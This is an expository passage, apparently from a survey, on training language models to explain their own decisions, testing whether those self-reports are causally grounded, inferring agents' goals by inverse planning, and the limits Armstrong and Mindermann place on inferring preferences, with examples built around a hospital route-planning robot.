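Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in two thirds of cases. If the training had taught only the format of the reply, accuracy on new questions would have stayed near chance. On features, a language model judge gave the trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B 76.2 points out of 100, compared with 58.5 for looking up the most similar feature in the training data and 40.1 for an untrained copy.

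A correct answer in the patching test is weak evidence that the explainer used the copied activations. An explainer for Qwen3-8B trained without them still scored 59.9%, only about 4 points less than one trained with them. It could make most of its predictions from the sentence and the place where the copying happened.

### Keeping up with a model that changes

Fine-tuning a model to explain how it made earlier decisions also changes the model, so it may no longer make decisions the same way. If an engineer fine-tunes a route planner like this and puts it back into service, its reports might describe how the earlier version chose routes rather than how the current one does.

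Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B on correct explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. Training minimises the following quantity:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error on the explanations}+\lambda\times\text{change in behaviour}$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty on changes in behaviour, which are measured by how far the model's probabilities for each answer have moved from the original ones. At λ = 0, behaviour can change by any amount as long as the explanations improve.

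The researchers used three tasks: multiple-choice questions with a hint, forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and requests that a model might refuse. The model had to predict how its response would change if the prompt left out the hint, the instruction framing the post in the first or third person, or the user's stated role, such as fiction writer.

The penalty reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, so some test cases had one correct explanation for the old behaviour and a different one for the new. In these cases the model gave the explanation that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on forum posts and 63% on refusals, although every training example described the old behaviour. A model that had memorised its training explanations would have favoured the one for the old behaviour, as the model did overall when the researchers removed the penalty.

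They also looked for a causal link inside the model by patching activations between pairs of prompts, one position at a time. Patches that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the successful training taught the model to base its report on some of the same internal signals that produce its answer.

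Guo and colleagues suspect that this works because the training explanations stay mostly true of the model as it changes. When they deliberately falsified some of the explanations, the effect appeared if at least 70% were true of the model's current behaviour, and disappeared at 60%. But they also trained Qwen3-8B entirely on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which were correct for Qwen only 53% of the time. Qwen still described its own behaviour more accurately than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. That result is hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold. They also found evidence against their account when they varied the size of the training steps.

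The model can also explain behaviour it learned from training that included no explanations. In one test, the researchers also trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented things. It then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer on 90.5% of these questions, and on 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A version without the nonsense training predicted this model's answers only at chance level. In another test, the extra training used warm, empathetic conversations, which make models more likely to agree with users, and the model's explanations again matched its changed behaviour. However, each model was trained on a single task with a single kind of cue, so it is unknown whether a general-purpose assistant would do as well.

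### The right words without the right cause

A report can be correct in ordinary conditions and still have no causal link to what it describes. For example, a robot might report its battery charge by counting the hours since someone last plugged it in. The report will usually be right, but it won't change if a technician swaps in an empty battery.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) call this failure causal bypass in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, and show that ordinary fine-tuning produces it. They trained small language models to report a single internal number, such as the activation of one neuron (one unit of the network) at one word of a text. This number would not be useful to a nurse, but researchers can overwrite it exactly and check whether the report changes to match.

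After fine-tuning on a neuron's true values, the models reported them accurately on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was reading. For neurons in the later layers, the reports mostly did no better than chance, apparently because the models had learned to estimate the value from the surrounding words. Reports on some early-layer neurons, however, still had a correlation of up to 0.86 with the new value.

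To reduce the bypass, the researchers overwrite the neuron during training as well. On some runs they insert a random value and train the model to report it, so the model can no longer succeed by estimating the value from the text. On other runs they leave the neuron alone and train the model to report its natural value. They also penalise changes in the model's other behaviour, much as Guo and colleagues do. This training removed most of the bypass while keeping reports on ordinary text as accurate as before. It helped most on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali.

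Tests need to cover both inserted and natural values, because a model that reports only the inserted ones may just be detecting that something is abnormal. The trained models could report on words at new positions, but not on neurons or layers that were missing from the training data.

A model that learns to explain the effect of hints could use the same shortcut. It could learn that hints change answers to obscure questions but not to easy ones, and predict the result without using whatever made it follow a particular hint. The correlation of 0.89 is evidence that Guo and colleagues' model did more than this. Li and colleagues did not report a comparable check.

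### Causes that nobody planted

With hints, the researcher knows in advance what to remove, but real prompts don't come with the likely cause marked. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated process for finding causes in real conversations. The process runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, and a second model looks for surprising behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

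In one case, Gemma-3-27B read a program containing a function that returns a random whole number. It said the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs. The function's two inputs had misleading names, "max" and "min", which caused the mistake. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", it occurred in only 1 of 30 runs.

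Each investigation supplies questions of the form "if the names were changed, would your answer change?" An edit counts as a cause if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a non-cause if it changed the rate by at most 15. The non-causes are hard to dismiss because the investigator thought them promising enough to test. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

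Models trained on these yes-or-no questions improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. They also improved on planted hints, which they had not trained on. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful, because a model could name a cause nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues warn that success with hints may not carry over to other causes. They cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

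### Whether a model has privileged access to itself

In most of these experiments, the best explainer of a model was a copy of that model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, the claim that a model can obtain information about itself that an outside observer can't get from its behaviour. If the claim is false, an engineer could train a separate model on the same experiments to explain the planner just as well, without relying on the planner's own account. Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations from models not trained to give them were consistently more informative than explanations from outside models, even stronger ones.

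Binder, Chua and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024) reports an early experiment that supports the claim. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and compared them with other models that predicted the same responses from the same information. The models predicted themselves better than the other models did, though both should have done equally well if there were no privileged access. As Binder and colleagues note, a model could do this by internally working out its response and then identifying the property from that. This would still be access that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require the model to observe its own workings.

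*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raises another objection to the comparison. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, and one may predict itself better simply because of those differences. A fair test needs to compare the model with another model that closely resembles it. If privileged access is real, the model should still predict itself better than the similar model can. Song and colleagues did not find introspection when they looked for it in models' knowledge of language.

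Li and colleagues' results on features include such a test, in which strict self-knowledge should put a copy of the target model ahead of other explainers. Llama-3-8B, which has the same architecture as Llama-3.1-8B and had very similar training, scored 77.0 at explaining Llama-3.1-8B's features. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2, which is not significantly different, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a version of it with extra training in following instructions scored 57.1, well above the 43.5 scored by a copy of the target.

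Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's advantage in describing its own activations follows from the architecture. A copy of the target model already uses the same internal code, whereas a different model must first learn to translate it. Results from Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model than the target, support this. Llama scored 63.9 when it had to learn the translation from scratch and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the translation separately.

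This explains the results on features well, but not the 25-point advantage that Qwen3-8B had on input ablation. In that test, the explainers received only the question and the hint as text, so neither had any activations to translate. A copy of Qwen may have succeeded by working out what Qwen would answer without the hint, as in the objection to Binder and colleagues' experiment. Testing a model very similar to Qwen would show whether it could do this equally well, but Li and colleagues compared Qwen only with Llama.

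Singh and colleagues also describe a controlled experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others that is relevant to motivating reasons. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which condo to buy, according to random weights for five attributes. The models saw the choices but never the weights. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighted each attribute, they gave answers that had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The correlation would have been close to zero if they had been guessing from common sense, as it was for models without the training. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for types of choice not included in that training.

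Herbert would want this kind of report from his hiring software because it would show how much weight the software gives to work experience. But the models may have stored a general fact about their preferences during training, rather than observed any particular decision. An outsider could also estimate these weights from enough of the models' choices.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey ran the most direct test of whether models have access to their internal states, and Singh and colleagues repeated it on open models. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected "thought". A model with no information about its activations would report an injection equally often whether or not there was one. Some of the Claude models reported an injection more often when there was one.

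Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were noticing only that something was odd. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. If models could detect injections specifically, they would not report one here. But Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported one. They also failed to tell the two conditions apart when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude model that Lindsey used. They expect models could learn the distinction with training.

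In another check, researchers re-examined studies in which models predicted labels calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input words did at least as well as the models. These classifiers had no access to the models' internal states, so they should have failed if the task had required it.

Singh and colleagues reserve "introspection" for a model that represents its own states as states, which is more than accurate reporting requires. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too high would be correct without any such representation. The nurse only needs the planner's report to depend on what drove the route. The experiments by Tang and Guo test for that dependence, but they don't settle whether the planner introspects.

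### What a developer can do now

The engineer is most likely to succeed with causes she can remove from the prompt, such as a porter's remark, a note about wet floors or the job title of the person asking. For each one, she runs the planner with and without it, several times if the answers vary, and records the difference. She should include many cases where the removal changes nothing. Otherwise the planner can score well by always reporting that the remark changed its answer. Even in Li and colleagues' test for Qwen3-8B, an explainer that always predicted a change would have been right 67% of the time about whether the answer changed.

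Plunkett's results suggest that a model can also be trained to report the weights it gives to different factors. A model can report on individual neurons included in the training data if the developer overwrites their values during training. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended accounts of why a model did something.

The engineer should hold back an entire kind of cause for testing. Holding back a random tenth of the questions tests very little, since the training set may contain nearly identical ones. She could train on porters' remarks and job titles and test on notes about wet floors, then test again on prompts from another hospital. Whenever the planner changes, she needs to rerun the experiments to get correct answers for the new version, then check whether its reports match the new answers or the old ones.

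Several results would suggest that the planner has learned a script. Its reports may mention the remark equally often whether or not deleting the remark changes the route, or they may still fit the earlier version of the planner after its behaviour has changed. If the engineer has access to the activations, she can alter the ones that carry the remark's influence and see whether the route changes but the report stays the same. She can also train a separate model on the same questions. If that model does equally well from the text alone, the planner's reports may still be true, but she has no evidence that they draw on anything inside the planner.

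For any single decision, she can delete the remark and run the planner again, which is more reliable than asking it. Li and colleagues also recommend checking a model's self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A trained report would save the most work if it identified a cause she hadn't thought to test. Open-ended explanations could do this, but current training improves them least.

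## Inferring the purpose of observed behaviour

A planner that saves its goal when it makes a decision can report that goal later. Porters walking down a corridor keep no such record, and neither do many AI agents, so an observer has to infer their purpose from their behaviour. The main method is inverse planning, which infers goals and beliefs by finding those that would have made the observed actions sensible.

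The hospital robot could use this method every day to infer where a porter with a bed is heading and keep out of his way. It could also tell a nurse that it stopped because the porter seemed to be on his way to the X-ray room.

### From an action back to a goal

The robot starts with a list of goals the porter might have. For each one, it works out how likely he would be to do what it has just seen him do. It then combines this with the prior, which is how likely each goal was before he moved, using Bayes' rule:

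$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{action})=\frac{P(\text{action}\mid\text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g}P(\text{action}\mid g)\,P(g)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the listed goals and makes their probabilities add up to 1.

To work out how likely an action is, the robot needs a model of how people choose. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, use a standard rule, in which people favour cheap actions but don't always take the cheapest:

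$$P(a\mid g)\propto\exp\bigl(-\beta\,C(a,g)\bigr)$$

*C*(*a*, *g*) is the cost of reaching goal *g* by the best plan that begins with action *a*, for example in minutes. β measures how strongly *C* affects the person's choices. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the action with the lowest *C*. At β = 1, each extra minute makes an action about 2.7 times less likely.

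Suppose the robot sees a porter turn left at a junction, and he can only be going to the X-ray room or the store.

| Porter's goal | Cost of turning left | Cost of turning right | Probability of turning left (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray room | 3 | 5 | 0.88 |
| Store | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |

If both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the porter is going to the X-ray room is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. If only one porter in five goes there at this hour, the left turn raises the probability from a prior of 0.2 to 0.65, so it is still evidence for the X-ray room.

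The result also depends on β. If porters wander and β is only 0.1, someone going to the X-ray room turns left 55% of the time and someone going to the store does so 45% of the time. With equal priors, a left turn then raises the probability of the X-ray room to only 0.55. More observations can make up for weak ones, because the robot can use each result as the prior for the next action. With β = 1 and equal priors, a second turn that favoured the X-ray room as strongly as the first would raise its probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

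### When the porter may be mistaken

A porter's choice of route depends on what he believes each route costs. Suppose a notice wrongly announced that the store had moved to the other end of the building, and half the porters believed it. A porter who believed the notice thinks that reaching the store costs 4 if he turns left and 6 if he turns right, so he turns left 88% of the time when he wants to go there.

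The robot now has four possibilities to compare. With β = 1 and equal priors, their probabilities after the left turn are as follows.

| Goal and belief | Probability after a left turn |
|---|---|
| X-ray room, knows where the store is | 0.32 |
| X-ray room, misled about the store | 0.32 |
| Store, knows where it is | 0.04 |
| Store, misled | 0.32 |

The probability that the porter is going to the X-ray room has fallen from 0.88 to 0.64, although he did the same thing. If the robot then sees a work order that sends him to the store, the probability that he was misled jumps to 0.88. The robot has to infer his goal and his belief together, because what it can conclude about one from his turn depends on the other. Which goal he has matters if the robot is meant to help, because a porter going to the X-ray room needs nothing, but one looking for the store is walking the wrong way and somebody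 should tell him.

### How closely people's judgments match the model

Inverse planning began as an account of how people understand each other. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people reason backwards from actions using a model of rational planning. They tested this in three experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

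In the first, 16 people watched animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. They were told that each dot was an intelligent alien. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the dot's way, and in some versions it had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for B. When the wall was solid, the same movements didn't lower their rating of B. The viewers were therefore considering a route that the dot had not taken.

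Baker and colleagues compared people's ratings with four models. In one, the dot has a single fixed goal. In another, the goal can change along the way, and in a third, the dot can make a stop on the way to its final goal. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the dot's latest movement. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path first and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with people's ratings.

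| Model | Judging during the movement | Judging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| May stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model, so the overall correlations are weak evidence that people use inverse planning. Better evidence comes from a few cases where the latest movement fitted A and B equally well but the earlier path favoured A. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as all three planning models predict, while the rule of thumb predicts roughly equal ratings.

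The model with one fixed goal matched people best when β was 0.5, whereas the model with changing goals did best at 2.0. The best value is lower for the fixed-goal model because in that model a detour can only be carelessness. If the goal can change, the same detour could also come from a careful person who changed their mind, so an observer's conclusion depends on which explanations the model allows.

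The dots had no minds, so the correlations show how closely the models match people's judgments, not whether those judgments are right. The models also assumed that the dot knew the whole maze, which rules out mistaken beliefs.

People also seem to use such inferences to decide whether someone is worth watching. In the game in Ying and colleagues' *Adaptive Social Learning*, players needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They could search for it themselves or watch another player who knew where it was, which carried a smaller penalty per step. The predictions of a model that inferred the other player's goal and weighed the penalty for watching against the penalty for searching correlated at 0.83 with how long people watched. Players rarely watched when they couldn't learn anything useful for their own goal from the other player's route.

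### Following a planner who makes mistakes

Suppose the porter walks almost to the store, stops, and goes back for the key card he forgot. Under the simple action rule, walking away from the store is evidence that he doesn't want to go there, but a person watching would conclude that he does.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models how people plan as well as how they act. In this model, a person looks ahead a limited and somewhat random number of steps, carries out the partial plan that looks most promising, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens. The model therefore allows for someone who forgets a key card but still wants to reach the store.

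The observer's program works through the following steps as it watches:

1. It starts with many guesses, each with its own goal and a plan that is still empty.
2. When a guess's plan doesn't cover the next moment, it extends the plan by a limited search.
3. After each observation, it gives more weight to guesses whose plans predicted what happened.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, it drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It also tries changing some guesses, either by substituting a goal close to where the person is now or by planning again from the point where the guess went wrong.

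The last step lets the program return to a goal it has dropped. The program also saves a lot of computation because it extends plans only as needed, while many earlier methods had to work out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

One example in the paper is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works once. An agent that wants the blue gem uses its only key to get closer to it, without noticing that it should first have collected two other keys, and can now never reach the gem. Some earlier methods assume that people pursue only goals they can achieve, so they would rule out the blue gem. The new method correctly infers that the agent wants it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than a standard Bayesian method for learning what an agent values from its behaviour, and often needed orders of magnitude less computation.

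People must still give the method a list of possible goals and a description of how the world works, including which keys open which doors. This is manageable for a maze, but it would be very hard to do for a hospital.

### Letting language models supply the parts

Language models contain a lot of information about what people might want and do in ordinary situations. Several recent systems use them to supply parts that programmers used to write by hand, though which parts varies between systems.

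*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP, in which a language model lists hypotheses about a person's preferences and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. The system then applies Bayes' rule using ordinary arithmetic.

One test of LAIP uses a case in which beliefs and goals are hard to separate. An agent can see that a Chinese restaurant is open, but not whether the Japanese one is. Mexican food is also available. The agent walks on until it can see the Japanese restaurant, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the same walk does not fit any clear preference.

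When the restaurant was closed, LAIP with the language model GPT-4o assigned a probability of 48.4% to the correct ranking, one of 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o on its own assigned it 1.2%, or 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. When the restaurant was open, LAIP assigned the same ranking 0.3%. With two other prompting methods, GPT-4o's confidence that the agent liked Chinese food best increased, apparently because the agent ended up eating it.

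A second study, with ten different walks and seven language models, compared the results with an exact calculation. LAIP's results correlated significantly with it for all seven models (0.94 for GPT-4o), while direct prompting produced no significant correlation for any of them. Leaving the final calculation to the language model made no difference with GPT-4o but made the results considerably worse with some smaller models.

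Gelpí and colleagues also used MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for things in an apartment. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about what the person wants.

| | Person's belief is true | Person's belief is false | Person has updated a belief | All goal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 85.8 | 76.7 | 65.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 48.0 | 42.7 | 2.7 | 34.0 |
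| LAIP with GPT-4 | 78.4 | 46.6 | 80.4 | 67.5 |

LAIP's average is close to the human average, but LAIP barely improves on GPT-4 when the person has a false belief, as the misled porter does. A robot that relied on LAIP might therefore do well on average and still fail to notice the people who most need its help.

In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), the language model has a narrower job. It only estimates how likely an action is for someone with a given goal and belief, and a Bayesian calculation adds up the evidence step by step. The researchers wanted the broad knowledge of a very large model without the expense of training it for this task. They trained a small model on 1,000 simulated household videos and used the change in its estimates to correct the large one:

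$$\text{corrected probability}\propto\text{large model}\times\frac{\text{small model after training}}{\text{small model before training}}$$

For example, if training doubles the small model's estimate that someone who wants milk will open the fridge, the large model's estimate also doubles, and the program then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

The full system answered 81.3% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, including those about beliefs, compared with 93.0% for people. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 4.6% improvement on the best earlier method. Without the extra training, increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised its score only from 65.2% to 69.4%.

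A language model can also write the whole description of a situation and leave the inference to a separate program. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, which works this way. A model that handles text and images reads the instructions for a task and writes formal rules for what actions are possible and what the agent might want, believe or find costly. It also converts the video into a list of positions and actions. An extended version of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program then infers the agent's goals, beliefs and costs.

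Some of the tests kept the maze and the agent's path the same but changed the rules, so that a key opened either every door of its own colour or only a door of a different colour. The same path may therefore suggest that the agent wants a different gem. LIRAS matched people's judgments better than any of the language models tested alone, including OpenAI's much larger o3. It also did better than a version in which the language model wrote the same formal description but then answered the questions directly. This suggests that the language model had trouble with the inference as well as with reading the scene.

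In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use language models to account for the options that people had but didn't take. In one example, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito. If they could easily have fetched a knife, they are probably close. If the truck had run out of food and sharing was the only way for both to eat, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence that they are close.

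One language model component suggests what else the pair could have done, and another scores each option for how well it satisfies their wishes, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A Bayesian model then treats cost as effort plus discomfort:

$$\text{discomfort}=\text{risk}\times(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

*I* is how intimate the relationship is, from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces discomfort. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that γ is 1, a shared bite has a risk of 5 and fetching a knife takes an effort of 2. Colleagues with an intimacy of 0.1 would feel a discomfort of 4.5 and should fetch the knife. A couple with an intimacy of 0.9 would feel a discomfort of 0.5 and can share the burrito. In six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people, the model captured what they inferred about desires, surroundings and relationships.

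The combined systems' advantage over language models alone may have shrunk, because the comparisons used GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3, which are no longer among the strongest models. The combined systems also bring in the language model's biases. Gelpí and colleagues warn that the language model may suggest stereotyped hypotheses, and Bayes' rule can only select from the hypotheses supplied.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) points out a different limitation: each probabilistic model so far covers a particular agent doing a particular task. The paper proposes putting the general knowledge into a small programming language, memo, with built-in words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A new situation would then need a new program but not a new theory of how minds work.

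### The same actions fit opposite goals

All of these systems assume that people generally try to get what they want. The actions themselves can't confirm this assumption.

Consider the porter who wants to reach the X-ray room, with β = 1 and costs of 3 for left and 5 for right. Now imagine another porter with the costs reversed, so that left costs −3 and right costs −5. He would like the journey to take as long as possible, which makes turning right better for him. But his β is −1, meaning that he tends to choose whatever serves his wishes worst. In the action rule, the two minus signs cancel:

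$$\exp\bigl(-(-1)\times(-C)\bigr)=\exp(-C)$$

Both porters turn left 88% of the time and will behave alike at every other junction, so a robot could follow one of them for years without being able to tell which it was. To help, the robot should show the first porter a shortcut and send the second the long way round.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which states what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. They prove that every reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, even when that behaviour is completely known, because some planner would produce the same behaviour from it.

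Other kinds of ambiguity are less serious. Doubling all the porter's costs and halving β also leaves his behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't change which routes he prefers. An observer who doesn't know whether someone wanted the X-ray room or the canteen next to it can wait until that person does something that distinguishes the two. When the person's rationality is unknown, however, different explanations of the same behaviour can imply different preferences, and further observation doesn't settle which is right.

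When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The program for the reversed porter is barely longer than the one for the ordinary porter, since it only adds two minus signs.

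Some absurd explanations are even among the simplest. One is that the porter has no preferences and just behaves this way. Another is that he values each action he takes for its own sake, so everything he does is a success. A sensible account of a real person has to specify their biases, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and how much it changes what they will pay for wine. The paper argues that this makes the sensible account longer than the absurd ones, but it presents this part as a conjecture. The results also depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

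### What can be said in reply

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and propose finding a small set of them to build into machines, which could then learn the rest from data.

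Baker and colleagues describe evidence that people start making such assumptions early. Infants between 6 and 12 months old expect a moving shape to take an efficient path to its goal, even after an obstacle has moved. This supports the idea that observers share an assumption of rationality, but it doesn't prove that the people they watch are rational.

Another response is to replace β with a more realistic model of how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do this with a limited planner, which excludes the reversed porter because it searches for ways to achieve its goal, however badly. But this exclusion is an assumption of the model, which also covers only one source of error. If porters also avoid the main lift out of superstition, a program that models only limited planning may infer that they want something on the stairs.

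Some researchers treat biases as a sensible use of limited thinking time, which would let researchers derive people's errors from their circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

The robot could ask the porter what he wants. For most purposes this is the best thing to do, but the robot still has to assume something about how his answer relates to what he actually wants. People's accounts of their own values also vary with details such as the order of the questions.

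How much the limit matters depends on the observer's task. Both porters turn left equally often, so a robot that only has to keep out of the way can use either description. The choice matters when the robot acts on the porter's behalf or tells someone else what he was trying to do. It is safe to assume that a porter wants to get where he is going. Observers may make different assumptions about what a person wants if they smoke but say they want to quit, and an explanation of that person's behaviour should state which assumption it uses.

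### Goals nobody listed and several goals at once

Inverse planning can also fail when the true goal is not on the list. Suppose the porter is going to the canteen, which costs 2 if he turns left and 6 if he turns right. If the robot's list has only the X-ray room and the store, it will still give the X-ray room 0.88, since the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to 1. With the canteen on the list and all three goals equally likely beforehand, the canteen gets 0.50, the X-ray room 0.44 and the store 0.06.

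The robot can sometimes detect that a goal is missing from the ones it considers. If the porter climbs the stairs to the roof, which would be unlikely if he were going to the X-ray room or the store, the robot should report that it doesn't know what he is doing. It can't detect a missing goal from the left turn, because someone going to the X-ray room would turn left.

A program can also propose goals itself instead of starting with a fixed list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) takes this approach to open-ended goal inference, using Bayesian reasoning to filter the proposals. LAIP gets its proposals from a language model. In one test, it inferred the tastes of a simulated office worker, Alice, from four meals. Three were foods she hadn't really wanted but ate for reasons such as illness or a lack of choice. LAIP gave a combined probability of 37.1% to two of her true preferences,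 Thai and Indian food, compared with 4.7% for the language model alone, which mostly concluded that she liked plain food. This is a single scenario, and LAIP could identify the true preferences only because they were among the 20 that the language model suggested.

People also often pursue several goals at once. The porter may turn left because it takes him both to the X-ray room and past a friend's office, although neither reason would have been enough on its own. A list of single goals can't represent this unless it includes the combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of goals. Baker and colleagues' model with a stop on the way covers a simple case, where one goal comes before another. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, notes that current methods for explaining agents by their purposes assume a single goal or pick the most probable ones.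 She knows of none that explains how an agent weighs several goals against each other.

### Purposes attributed to opaque AI agents

Montese studies machines such as self-driving cars, whose decision process may be too complex to read. She and her colleagues use intention-aware policy graphs to infer a car's purposes from recordings of its driving. Each point in the graph is a type of situation, and the links show how often the car took each action there and what happened next. The researchers list desires the car might have, such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. The car's "intention" to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its current situation, added up over all the paths in the graph that lead to the desire being fulfilled.

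The method can use a graph built from real driving scenes to answer questions such as "Why did the car stop?" The answer might be that the car had a high intention to avoid collisions and that stopping served that intention. The method can also flag odd behaviour, such as ignoring stop signs.

Montese points out that this measure combines the car's choices with the effects of road conditions. Suppose one car brakes at a junction 90% of the time, but the road is icy and braking works only half the time. Another brakes 45% of the time on a dry road, where braking always works. Both have an intention to stop of 0.45. She proposes calculating the highest value each car could reach if it always chose the best action. This maximum is 0.5 for the first car and 1 for the second, so only the first does nearly everything it can to stop. She describes this as work in progress and also plans to map which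 of an agent's goals help or hinder each other.

A purpose attributed in this way may differ from the one the system holds. By the working definition of a rationale, a goal belongs to the system's reasons only if it was present when the system decided and affected the decision. An intention in the policy graph is only the probability that something will happen, which is a much weaker standard. If a fault makes a car brake at a particular billboard every time, and someone lists "stop at the billboard" as a desire, the car will have a high intention to stop there. The graph would predict the car's behaviour correctly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the car was trying to stop at the billboard.

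An observer can tell a goal from a side effect by changing the situation so that the two no longer occur together. Suppose the hospital robot's usual route passes a charging point, and a visitor concludes that the robot goes that way to be near a charger. An engineer can move the charger and see whether the route changes. If it doesn't, the visitor's explanation was wrong.

Such tests narrow down the possible purposes but do not overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's limit. The limit may be a bigger problem when inferring the purposes of AI agents than those of people. A nurse watching a porter can rely on knowing what people usually want and what mistakes they usually make, but an AI system trained in an unusual way may have different aims and make different mistakes. Montese asks whether explanations by purpose can be reliable at all for agents that contain language models, and leaves the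 question open.

When a robot bases a decision on a purpose it has inferred for someone else, its explanation should present that purpose as a guess. For example, "I waited because I thought the porter was taking the bed to the X-ray room" is still true if he was going to the canteen.

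## Working out what the audience does not know

When the nurse asks why the robot took the service corridor, the robot has to guess about her mind, as it does when it watches a porter, but this time it has to guess what she already knows. If she locked the main door herself, telling her that it is locked won't answer her question.

### Explanations depend on what the listener knows

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) make the listener's knowledge part of the definition of an explanation. Their example, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, is a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after working for years in asbestos manufacturing. A listener who already knows that asbestos causes lung cancer needs to be told about his job, while one who already knows about his job needs to be told that asbestos causes lung cancer.

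The definition represents a person's knowledge as the set of situations she considers possible. A fact explains an event to her if it meets four conditions:

1. The event happens in every situation she considers possible, so she has no doubt about what she wants explained.
2. In every one of those situations where the fact is true, it is a cause of the event.
3. The fact includes nothing unnecessary.
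4. She thinks the fact may be true and may be false, so it would be news to her.

Later versions relax the last condition. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), a fact the listener already knows can still be an explanation, but a trivial one.

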